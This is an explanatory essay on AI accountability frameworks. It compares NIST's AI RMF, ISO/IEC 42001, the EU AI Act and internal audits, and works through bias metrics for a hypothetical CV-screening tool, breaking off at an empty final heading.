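# AI accountability frameworks and how companies manage AI risk in practice

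## What would it take for a company to be accountable for an AI system?

AI accountability concerns who has to explain how they built or used an artificial intelligence system, to whom they owe the explanation, and what happens if the explanation is inadequate. The question comes up wherever companies hand decisions, or parts of decisions, to software, as many now do in hiring, lending and medicine. Governments, standards bodies, researchers and companies have written many documents about it. Those that set out who should answer for an AI system, for what, to whom and by what procedure are called accountability frameworks. Researchers who study companies tend to find that daily work follows the frameworks only in part. How large that gap is and what causes it are open questions.

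Accountability is hard to assign when several companies contribute to an AI system. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an employer buys a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The vendor built the tool on a general-purpose model (an AI model that can serve many tasks), which it rents from the company that trained it. The tool marks down applicants with career breaks, so a recruiter who reads only the top fifty CVs never opens the application of a well-qualified woman who spent three years at home with her children. The recruiter trusted the ranking, the employer trusted the vendor, the vendor trusted the model, and the company that trained the model didn't know anyone was using it to sort CVs. The vendor and the model company are usually called developers, because they build AI, and the employer is called a deployer, because it puts AI to use.

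### Accountability as a relationship

Most writers on AI accountability start from a definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which set out to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable. Bovens found that the word was used too loosely and defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum may question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a board, a regulator, a court or a journalist.

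Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible sanctions, because without them an actor is only supplying information without commitment. He prefers the milder word "consequences", however, since an ombudsman with no power to fine anybody can still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career.

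*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) applies this definition to software. The review drew on 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018, including 93 core articles, and grouped their arguments under five elements from Bovens: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences.

In the CV case, even the actor is hard to identify. Outsiders cannot easily work out who contributed what, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One common remedy is to hold the organisation as a whole to account and let it pursue the question down its own chain of command. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) add in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that the accountable party may be someone who did not directly cause the harm, chosen because they can pay, hold a senior position or can explain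 what happened. By that reasoning, the employer is a natural candidate, even though it wrote none of the code.

There are also several possible forums, with different concerns. The employer's board may care about cost, a regulator about discrimination, and the applicant about her own rejection. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites the World Bank as an institution that is closely accountable to the governments behind it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a vendor can send the employer every report the contract requires while a rejected applicant has nobody to ask about the decision.

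The relationship is whatever obliges the actor to answer, such as a law, a contract, a line of management or a voluntary promise. The employer has a contract with the vendor, but the applicant has no contract with either developer. The criteria determine what counts as a good answer. A vendor could prove that its tool predicts job performance well without proving that it treats men and women alike, or the reverse. Consequences might include a fine, a cancelled contract or a manager's lost bonus.

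A few authors hold that the AI itself should be accountable. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, complains that too often people cannot question an AI, discuss its answers with it, or sanction it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, take the more common view that algorithms are neither moral nor legal agents, so the organisations behind them must be accountable. This view is also more useful for a company, since penalties such as a lost bonus have no effect on a ranking tool.

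### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Three neighbouring words often stand in for accountability, and each leaves something out.

Transparency means making information available. Bovens treats it as a precondition for accountability, because a forum needs information, but publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) similarly argues that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. The CV vendor would be transparent if it posted its test results on a website, but it would not have accounted to anyone unless a customer or regulator asked about them.

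Responsibility is harder to separate from accountability, partly because writers disagree about what it means. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, argues that moral responsibility may rest on a person's own view of their conduct, while accountability requires answering to someone else. An engineer who worries about the ranking is taking responsibility, but is not accountable until someone else can demand an explanation. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) instead uses "responsibility" for duties that people define in advance, and treats it as one component of accountability.

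Someone can also be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Lechterman describes a philosophical view that rules this out, and contrasts it with that of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that people may have to answer for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. Nissenbaum's view fits companies better, because an employer that had to answer only for faults it had personally committed could easily avoid accountability by buying a tool from someone else.

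Liability is legal responsibility that carries sanctions. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* counts it as part of accountability, while Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, warn against treating the two as interchangeable. The warning has some force, because the employer could settle the applicant's claim through its insurer without anyone finding out why the tool ranked her so low. She would be compensated, but the next applicant with a career break would get the same treatment. A company can also hold people accountable where there is no liability, as when its board questions a manager closely and withdraws a tool even though no law requires it.

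### How the concern arose

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it, which Cooper and colleagues (Nissenbaum among them) later restated for machine learning. One is many hands, where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Another is treating bugs as unavoidable, so that errors are nobody's fault. A third is blaming the computer, as when a recruiter says that "the system" rejected someone. The fourth is ownership without liability, where software companies use licence terms to keep the rights to a product while disclaiming responsibility for the harm it does. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies the four barriers to a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. All four also apply to the CV case with little adjustment.

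Twenty years later, organizations began publishing ethical principles for AI in large numbers. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing AI principles or guidelines and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies 18; Google and SAP both published theirs in 2018. Responsibility featured in 60 of the 84, but Jobin and colleagues counted accountability, liability and "acting with integrity" under the same heading, so the figure doesn't show how many documents provided for a forum or for any consequence. They also found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

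The Australian Government's voluntary AI principles include one on accountability. According to the summary in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and accountable for its outcomes, and human oversight should be possible. An employer could adopt this principle in full and still not have decided who is responsible for the CV tool.

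Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed an internal audit before launch in response to complaints that AI principles were vague and gave little means of holding anyone to account. A dedicated team of employees checks a product against the company's declared principles and produces documents at each stage of development, and the findings can lead the company to abandon the product. The proposal borrows from industries with longer safety traditions. Makers of medical devices, for instance, must keep a file showing how they designed, tested and changed a device, and aerospace engineers list the ways a design could fail before anyone builds it.

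The main reasons to audit an AI system inside the company are access and timing. Outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when a system may already have hurt people, and often see only its outputs, while employees can examine the training data and the model. But internal auditors work for the company they are checking and report mostly to colleagues, so the actor and the forum belong to the same organisation. Raji and colleagues see internal audits as a complement to external scrutiny. The audit documents could supply material for that scrutiny, but only if people outside the company can obtain them.

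### Why risk management became the vehicle

An audit of this kind is largely an exercise in foreseeing harm, and several authors have concluded that companies should pursue accountability through the routines they already use to foresee it. Hohma, Boch and colleagues explained why in *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance* (2023), then tested the idea in workshops with practitioners. They reason that asking who is accountable for a system mostly means asking who is accountable for the harm it causes, whether it malfunctions or works exactly as designed. A harm that has not yet happened is a risk, and companies have long managed risks with set roles and procedures, so they need not invent accountability for AI from nothing.

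The best-known general guide is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000 and published by the International Organization for Standardization. Hohma and colleagues summarise the process as four steps, which the employer in the CV case might take like this:

1. **Identify.** Staff write down what could go wrong. The tool might rank women lower, leak personal data, or change its behaviour when the vendor updates it.
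2. **Assess.** They estimate how likely each of these is and how bad it would be, and decide which ones the company cannot accept.
3. **Control.** They do something about those. They might test the tool before using it, have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs, or decline to buy it.
4. **Monitor and report.** They check whether the measures work, tell whoever needs to know, and start again when something changes.

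Under the full standard, organisations also settle the scope and the criteria for judging risks at the start, and consult the people concerned throughout. ISO notes that controls may not always have the intended effect, which is the reason for the fourth step. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. The standard is guidance, not a basis for certification, so no company can use an ISO 31000 certificate to prove that it manages its risks well.

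AI strains the cycle because systems can keep changing after release. Hohma and colleagues observe that an ordinary product is ideally technically mature when it goes on sale, whereas a self-learning system keeps changing. Systems built on another company's model change even if they learn nothing from their users, because providers alter models and their instructions after release, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out. The employer may therefore learn little from a careful test in March about the tool it is running in June.

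More fundamentally, risk management differs from accountability because it starts from the company's own objectives. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and its guide is written for organisations managing the risks they face. An employer therefore counts a rejected applicant's lost chance as a risk only if fair treatment is one of its objectives or it fears a lawsuit. A company can also run the whole risk management cycle diligently without explaining itself to anyone. Hohma and colleagues regard risk governance as covering all of Wieringa's elements, but that seems generous when no forum outside the team sees the results. Bovens's account suggests how risk management and accountability fit together. Accountability looks back at what an actor did, but actors who expect hard questions adjust their conduct beforehand. Risk management gives them a way to do that and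 something to show when they are questioned.

### What an observer would see

If the employer were accountable for the CV tool in practice, a visitor with access to its offices and files could find six things.

| Sign | In the CV-screening case |
|---|---|
| A risk owner | A named manager must see that the tool does not screen out suitable people, and has the authority to act |
| A chosen test with a pass mark | The employer compares the rates at which the tool shortlists women and men, and requires the women's rate to be at least 0.8 of the men's |
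| A record of results | A dated file shows the figures, the version of the tool and who reviewed them |
| Someone able to stop the tool | The manager can send recruiters back to reading CVs by hand without waiting for the vendor |
| A route for complaints | Rejected applicants can have a person reread their CV and can get a reply with reasons |
| A consequence for failure | The employer withholds payment, drops the vendor or holds the manager to account at the next review |

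Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool shortlists 120 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75, which is below the pass mark, and the tool fails. The pass mark has changed what the company does if the manager then suspends the tool and the vendor has to fix it or lose the contract. But applicants are no better off if the manager files the result and keeps using the ranking, even though the employer has an owner, a test and a record.

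A framework is only conceptual for a company while these items are unfilled, and it becomes practice when they shape decisions. Many companies may fall in between, having filled in every item on paper without any of them ever delaying a launch. The list also doesn't establish whether 0.8 is the right number. Lechterman argues that holding people accountable can show whether they met a standard but not which standard they should adopt, so a company could show all six signs and still hold itself to a poor standard.

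Lechterman also offers a way to sort the failures. For accountability, the parties must agree on who owes what account to whom and by which standard, and the party that owes the account must be able to give it. The employer and the vendor may each assume that the other is testing for bias. Or they may agree that the vendor will test, but the vendor then finds that it cannot explain the rankings of a model it did not train. A clearer contract would solve the first problem but do little for the second.

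Each company in the chain needs its own version of the list, because none of them sees the whole system. Chaturvedi and colleagues identify the records that others can use to hold each party accountable. For the model company, these include evaluation reports and a model card, which briefly describes a model and its limits. The vendor has its application logs and the reasons for its design, the employer has its policies and allocation of roles, and the recruiter has a record of having reviewed the output. Few of these records are public. An applicant can probably find the complaints address on the employer's website, but she cannot tell whether the manager has ever had the authority to switch the tool off. Whether a company has published a policy is therefore only weak evidence of whether the six things exist.

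## What do the main frameworks ask of a company, and what do they leave open?

Before the employer in the CV case can account for its tool, it has to settle what to measure, what result is good enough, who decides, what records to keep and what to do after a bad result. Four published frameworks can help: a voluntary one from a US government agency, a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC against which companies can seek certification, a European Union law, and an internal audit procedure from Raji and colleagues that any company may adopt. They differ greatly in legal force, but all leave the hardest of these choices to the company.

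Many companies report that they take notice of at least three of the four frameworks. For Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in 2025 which rules and standards influenced their decisions on responsible AI, the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% cited the EU AI Act, 36% the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and 33% the US framework. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, came first with 60%, while 12% reported no influence. The survey had no responses from China, and the ISO standard and the US framework were new options in 2025, so the figures show no trend for either. The reported influence may also be slight, since a company could cite a framework after borrowing a few headings for its AI policy. At the time of the survey, the EU AI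 Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply to anyone.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It has four functions, which break down into 72 short statements of results a company should achieve. The employer might work through them like this:

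1. **Govern.** It writes down who does what, trains its staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.
2. **Map.** It describes what the tool is for and whom it could affect, estimates how likely and how large each effect is, and records how much risk it will tolerate. It should then know enough to decide provisionally whether to go ahead.
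3. **Measure.** It chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and tests the tool before and during use. People who did not build the tool take part, and the employer notes any risk that it cannot or will not measure.
4. **Manage.** It decides whether to proceed, ranks the risks, and mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts each of them. Someone has the job of switching off a tool that misbehaves, and affected people hear about errors.

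NIST does not intend its AI Risk Management Framework as a checklist. Companies may use the parts that suit them and, once they have a governance structure, carry out the framework's functions in any order.

Under MEASURE 2.11, the statement on bias, a company should evaluate the fairness and bias risks it has mapped and document the results. An engineer needs a metric and a pass mark to do this, and NIST leaves both to human judgment. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and a company whose sector has no established guidelines should define a reasonable tolerance for itself. NIST advises companies to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, but otherwise leaves them to decide what is acceptable.

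NIST's framework is voluntary, but other rules can give companies a legal reason to follow it. A 2025 Texas law, for instance, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through internal review and otherwise substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. NIST cautions that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives inside a company. In 2023, it also put off the question of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

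### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible AI Question Bank* that the standard is open both to organisations that provide AI and to those that only use it. It shares its structure with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so the process will be familiar to companies already certified under either one.

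The company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns roles. The company then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against them, and separately assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. It compares its planned measures with a list of 38 controls in an annex to the standard, and explains in a "statement of applicability" which controls it has adopted or left out. It then runs the management system, audits it internally, has management review the results, and corrects what went wrong.

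A company that wants a certificate hires an independent certification body, which inspects the system and usually returns every year of a three-year term. If the auditor finds an unmet requirement, the company must meet it or risk losing the certificate. No law requires companies to follow the standard, but a vendor that ignores it may lose customers who insist on certification.

One control requires the company to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, including the criteria. At the CV vendor, an engineer would have to turn this into a test plan with a pass mark. The auditor can check that the plan exists, that someone carried it out and that the designated managers approved the remaining risks. But the standard sets no numerical limit on how far shortlisting rates may differ between groups, so the auditor would struggle to fail a vendor that set a lenient pass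 mark and stuck to it. The certificate also applies to a management system, which may serve only part of the company, and not to a product. An employer that sees the certificate on the vendor's website still needs to ask whether its scope includes the CV tool and what the tool scored.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, but most of its duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, including tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", which uses it. When an employer buys a hiring tool, the vendor is the provider, but the employer takes over that role if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that sell systems there or whose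 systems produce output for use there.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates how serious they are, including under foreseeable misuse. It adds what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and reduces the risks until it can judge what remains acceptable. Unlike a company that follows ISO 31000, a provider subject to Article 9 has to consider a rejected applicant's right to equal treatment whether or not fairness is among its goals.

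The article is also stricter than NIST's framework about testing. Providers must test a system before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A provider therefore cannot run several measures of bias and then choose the most flattering result, but it still chooses the metric and the threshold. The technical file must state the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

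Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures. Under point (m) of its first paragraph, the system must include "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for everything else on the article's list, such as testing, data management, risk management and reporting serious incidents. The vendor must therefore make someone responsible for bias testing. The Act does not specify how senior that person should be or whether they can stop a release, and it allows smaller companies simpler arrangements.

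Point (m) covers only part of accountability as Bovens defines it, because it divides up work inside the vendor and gives the applicant nobody to question. Other articles partly address this. The employer must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out, and an applicant significantly affected by the decision can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in it.

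Before selling a recruitment tool, the vendor assesses its own compliance, with no outside inspector. National authorities can later demand the vendor's documents, order it to correct or withdraw the tool, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force less than a week earlier and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The earlier date applies to recruitment tools, and the later one to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Until December 2027, a vendor of recruitment tools faces no penalty for not complying with Articles 9 and 17, although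 discrimination law still applies to the employer's hiring.

### The internal audit of Raji and colleagues

The audit that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 has five stages. During scoping, the auditors check the product's intended use against the company's principles and consider whom it might harm. During mapping, they find out who worked on each part, interview those people and start a list of ways the product could fail. They then use a checklist to collect documents, including model cards and datasheets that record where a dataset came from and what it contains. During testing, they try to make the system fail and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, the auditors and the product team compare the results with the company's principles, agree on a plan for fixing problems and file a summary report. Managers then decide whether to launch.

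Raji and colleagues illustrated the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that had two clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wanted a tool to screen families for child abuse. The example shows why two systems can need very different levels of scrutiny, but because it is fictional, it cannot show whether real auditors would manage to stop a product that a client was paying for.

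If the CV vendor adopted this procedure and had a principle of "fairness", its auditors would have to decide which groups to compare, which metric to use, and whether to rate a given gap as high, medium or low severity. The procedure binds only the companies that adopt it, and a vendor's managers could read the auditors' report and launch the tool anyway.

### What an engineer still has to decide

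Under all four instruments, an engineer at the vendor or the employer eventually has to judge whether the CV tool treats groups of applicants similarly enough to go live.

| Instrument | Metric | Pass mark | Owner | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Company chooses | Company sets its own risk tolerance | Executives take responsibility; company assigns other roles | Documented results and a note of unmeasured risks | Company decides whether to proceed; no outside penalty |
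| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company chooses | Company sets its own risk criteria | Top management assigns roles; designated managers accept remaining risks | Risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability, audit records | Correction or loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act | Provider chooses before testing | Provider sets it before testing, to suit the purpose | Provider allocates responsibilities in writing | Technical file with signed test reports | Correction, withdrawal or a fine, once the duties apply |
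| Raji and colleagues' audit | Auditors and product team choose | Company judges results against its own principles | Auditors run the review; managers decide on launch | Checklist, test results, risk ratings, summary report | Fixes or no launch, if managers agree |

The frameworks are most specific about evidence. They all also call for named roles, though a company may assign them to people with little power. None supplies a metric or a pass mark, and only the EU AI Act carries a public penalty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern for general-purpose AI, where most risk management initiatives are voluntary and a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law.

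### One tool, several measures of bias

Suppose the CV tool ranks 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the employer can reliably tell which are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 600 | 500 |
| Shortlisted | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 450 | 300 |
| **Share of all applicants shortlisted** | 50% | 40% |
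| **Share of qualified applicants shortlisted** | 75% | 60% |
| **Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted** | 12.5% | 20% |

The oldest test compares the share of all applicants selected from each group, as the employer did earlier for women and men. Its pass mark of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines of 1978. Here the ratio is 40/50, or 0.80, so the tool just passes. But the rule is a rule of thumb. Under the same guidelines, smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and chance alone would almost never produce a ten-point gap between groups of this size.

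Qualified applicants may care more about the next row, which shows that a qualified person in group A has a 75% chance of reaching the shortlist, while an equally qualified person in group B has a 60% chance. Whether the tool passes on this measure depends on whether the employer sets its limit as a ratio or as a gap in percentage points. The ratio is 60/75, again 0.80, so the tool would pass a second time if the employer applied the four-fifths rule to qualified applicants. If the employer instead allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points, the tool would pass on overall selection, where the gap is ten points, but fail on qualified applicants, where the gap is fifteen.

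Unqualified applicants from group B are more likely to be shortlisted than those from group A. The tool makes more mistakes of both kinds about group B, so 90% of the people it shortlists from group A are qualified but only 75% of those from group B. A manager who looked only at these percentages might conclude that the tool was too generous to group B.

The vendor cannot fix this by making all three rows equal, because the tool would then be useless. If a tool shortlists a share *t* of qualified people and a share *f* of unqualified people, and a share *p* of the group is qualified, the overall selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. In the example, *p* is 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Giving group B the same *t* and *f* as group A (75% and 12.5%) would produce a selection rate of about 44%, below group A's 50%. To reach 50% while keeping *t* at 75%, the tool would have to shortlist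 25% of the unqualified people in group B, twice the share in group A. When the groups differ in *p*, all three rows can match only if *t* equals *f*, which means the tool shortlists qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

The metric also determines what evidence the employer must gather. The employer can calculate overall selection rates from a list of applicants, their groups and the results. To calculate the rates for qualified applicants, it has to know how many of the 1,100 rejected people were qualified, so someone must read at least a sample of their CVs and apply a definition of "qualified". If that definition comes from the employer's past hiring decisions, it will carry over any bias in them.

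An engineer told to "assess bias" could satisfy that instruction by reporting either the ratio of 0.80 or the fifteen-point gap alone. Unless someone senior has chosen between the two measures, whoever writes the test script decides. Stanford HAI finds a similar problem with broader goals, such as privacy and fairness, where improving one can worsen the other and no framework exists for handling the trade-off.

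### The case for open wording

The vagueness is partly deliberate. NIST wrote one text for organisations of every size and sector, and a pass mark that suits a hiring tool would make little sense for a tool that looks for tumours, where the main concern may be how many it misses. Companies can also legitimately accept different levels of risk, and those levels change over time.

*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) points out that drafting of the EU AI Act began before generative AI became prominent, so provisions aimed at the concerns of that time may fit later systems badly. It suggests that laws, which are hard to amend, should mostly set general direction and processes, while industry standards, which are easier to update, should deal with particular problems. Most of the writers worked at Google, which would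 benefit from flexible rules, but they accept that the law should ban some uses outright and that detailed requirements suit well-understood risks.

Fixed numbers can also encourage companies to aim only at meeting the number. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify a metric. If the CV tool had shortlisted only 375 people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.75. The vendor could have raised it to 0.80 by adding 25 rejected applicants from group B at random, without making the tool any better at recognising qualified people.

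These are good reasons to keep numbers out of a general framework, but weaker reasons to have none anywhere, particularly in hiring, where US officials settled on a rule of thumb in 1978. The defence holds only if more specific documents supply what the general ones omit.

### How much of the detail exists

The Playbook, an online companion to NIST's framework, is meant to be the first source of detail. Its chapter on measurement, NIST's *Measure*, gives much more detail than the framework's single statement on bias. It advises companies to identify the possible harms and the groups at risk, quantify the harms, and define both acceptable differences and what they will do when a difference is too large. It also suggests recording which metrics the company considered and rejected, and checking whether the person who receives complaints has authority to modify, limit or stop the system.

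A company that followed all this would have addressed every column of the table above, but it might still have to rely on its own judgment. For example, the Playbook's suggested metrics include "demographic parity", which compares the share of all applicants shortlisted in each group, and "equal opportunity", which compares the share of qualified applicants shortlisted in each group. The Playbook does not say which to prefer in hiring, and it leaves the acceptable difference to company policy, the law and ethical standards. For high-priority risks, NIST refers companies to existing rules in their sector and suggests they draw up their own response plans where there are no such rules.

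NIST also planned "profiles" that adapt the framework to particular settings, and in 2023 it gave hiring as an example. Its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, but no hiring profile. In 2024, a group funded by the US Department of Labor partly filled this gap with a hiring framework that is based on NIST's and focuses on disabled applicants. NIST is now revising the main framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

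*NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a NIST draft that sets out a four-stage method for designing evaluations. The draft is open for comment until 6 October 2026. The method is meant to help organisations build their own tests instead of using "one-size-fits-all" ones. That may improve the tests, but the employer will still have to choose which measure of bias should decide the matter.

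In the EU, the detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, and their lateness was one of its main reasons for proposing the postponement. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a vendor no presumption of compliance with the Act, because the European bodies have been drafting a separate standard for the quality management system in Article 17.

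Sector rules are more developed in banking. OCC (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. It has separate parts on governance, vendors, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge by internal auditors. A bank's lending tool would therefore be reviewed by a specific body with prepared questions, while the employer's CV tool generally would not. However, the document presents its risk tiers and controls as illustrative. New York City requires the ratio of selection rates to be calculated for some automated hiring tools but sets no pass mark.

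Researchers have also tried to supply the missing detail. Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, examined 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and found that most were meant for any sector but gave little guidance on adapting them to a particular one. The frameworks also relied mainly on the assessor's subjective judgment. The team took 382 questions from five of them, including NIST's, then merged, revised and tried them out with AI projects to produce a bank of 245 questions in 26 risk categories. Executives get general questions and developers get specific ones, so a manager's "yes" should rest on answers from the people who did the work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions can encourage box-ticking, and want companies to back each answer with evidence. The employer could answer "yes" to a question about testing for bias and attach the figures for groups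 A and B, but would still have to decide whether a fifteen-point gap between qualified applicants was acceptable.

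## Why do accountability ideas tend to stay conceptual?

An employer that has worked through the frameworks still has to choose a measure of bias for its AI tool, set a pass mark and give someone the power to switch the tool off. Many companies seem to stop before that point, and researchers disagree about why. Some say the frameworks are too broad, because they had to be vague for everyone to accept them. Others say that nobody knows how to measure some of the harms, that nobody is in a position to make companies explain themselves, that the work is divided among many companies, or that researchers write more frameworks than they test. Some are less worried, and think companies already know how to manage risk but haven't had long enough to apply that knowledge to AI.

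Several of these could be true of the same company, but they call for different remedies. A new regulator would do little about a harm that nobody can measure, and if nobody questions a company, a better metric would not help much either. Munn (2022) combines the complaints in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. He calls AI principles meaningless because people contest them and struggle to apply them, isolated because the industry and education system around them largely ignore ethics, and toothless because they carry no consequences.

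### The price of agreement

Principles that governments, companies and campaigners can all accept, for uses as different as sentencing and insurance, have to be very general. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the resulting agreement is mostly an illusion. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested concepts, which people can reasonably interpret in conflicting ways, and the conflict appears only when someone tries to apply them. In the CV case, a personnel director and a campaigner for returning parents could sign the same statement of principles and then disagree over the first test, because the director may think fairness means holding every CV to the same standard, while the campaigner thinks it means ignoring career breaks.

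Mittelstadt adds that support for a principle doesn't carry over to the rules people derive from it. Making a principle more specific involves new choices, and each needs its own justification. The employer can't defend a pass mark of 0.8 by pointing out that everyone supports fairness.

Medical ethics also rests on a few broad principles, yet doctors manage to apply them. Mittelstadt credits this to four things that AI development lacks. First, doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An engineer at the CV vendor has no such duty to applicants. Second, medicine has a long tradition of describing what a good doctor does. Third, it has institutions, such as ethics committees and professional boards, that apply principles to difficult cases. Fourth, a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise. The main professional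 associations in computing can expel an engineer, but the engineer can keep working because most countries require no licence to write software.

The best evidence in Mittelstadt's paper comes from research on codes of conduct. One study found that the code of a leading computing association had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour found that merely having a code made no discernible difference, and that codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This strongly supports the point about sanctions but is weaker evidence about abstraction, because a precise code that nobody enforced might fail just as badly.

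Defenders of principles can reply that Mittelstadt expects the wrong thing from principles. A medical student can't work out which drug to prescribe from "Do no harm", but repeating it may affect what the student notices and worries about. An engineer who has heard a lot about fairness may be quicker to ask how a CV-screening tool treats career breaks, and more willing to follow a detailed rule later.

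A bigger difficulty is that the need for agreement explains only why documents meant for everybody are vague. The employer can choose a pass mark for its own tool without the consent of governments or rival companies, so if it hasn't chosen one, there must be another reason.

### Harms without an agreed measure

A company may not know what to measure, and without a measure it can't test whether it has met a duty. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article that draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives, quotes an executive who said that companies know how to audit financial statements but have no generally accepted accounting principles for fairness. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) similarly notes that measures may not yet exist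 for many of the field's goals, and that people dispute how to quantify ideas like fairness.

Some harms are much harder to count than shortlisting rates. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in designing or governing AI systems used to combat human trafficking. Most trafficking is hidden, so developers look for indirect signs. But features of escort advertisements that some systems treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements by consenting sex workers, and supposed signs of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. Official statistics don't resolve this. One interviewee, a researcher at an international organisation, pointed out that a change in recorded cases reflects how many people received help, which may have little to do with how many were exploited. A developer could test a system thoroughly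 against such records and still not know how often it casts suspicion on innocent people.

The employer has a milder version of this problem. It can count the women on its shortlist, but it will never find out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

An accepted convention can often stand in for an exact measure. Accountants don't know exactly how fast a delivery van loses value, so they use an accepted method of depreciation, and auditors check that they applied it. The four-fifths rule in US hiring is a similar convention. A measure of fairness doesn't have to be perfect to be useful for accountability, provided that the company fixes it in advance and others can see and challenge it. This approach works fairly well for hiring but less well for trafficking, where an inaccurate convention could send the police to the wrong address. It also requires someone with the authority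 to set the convention and insist on it.

### Nobody with the power to ask

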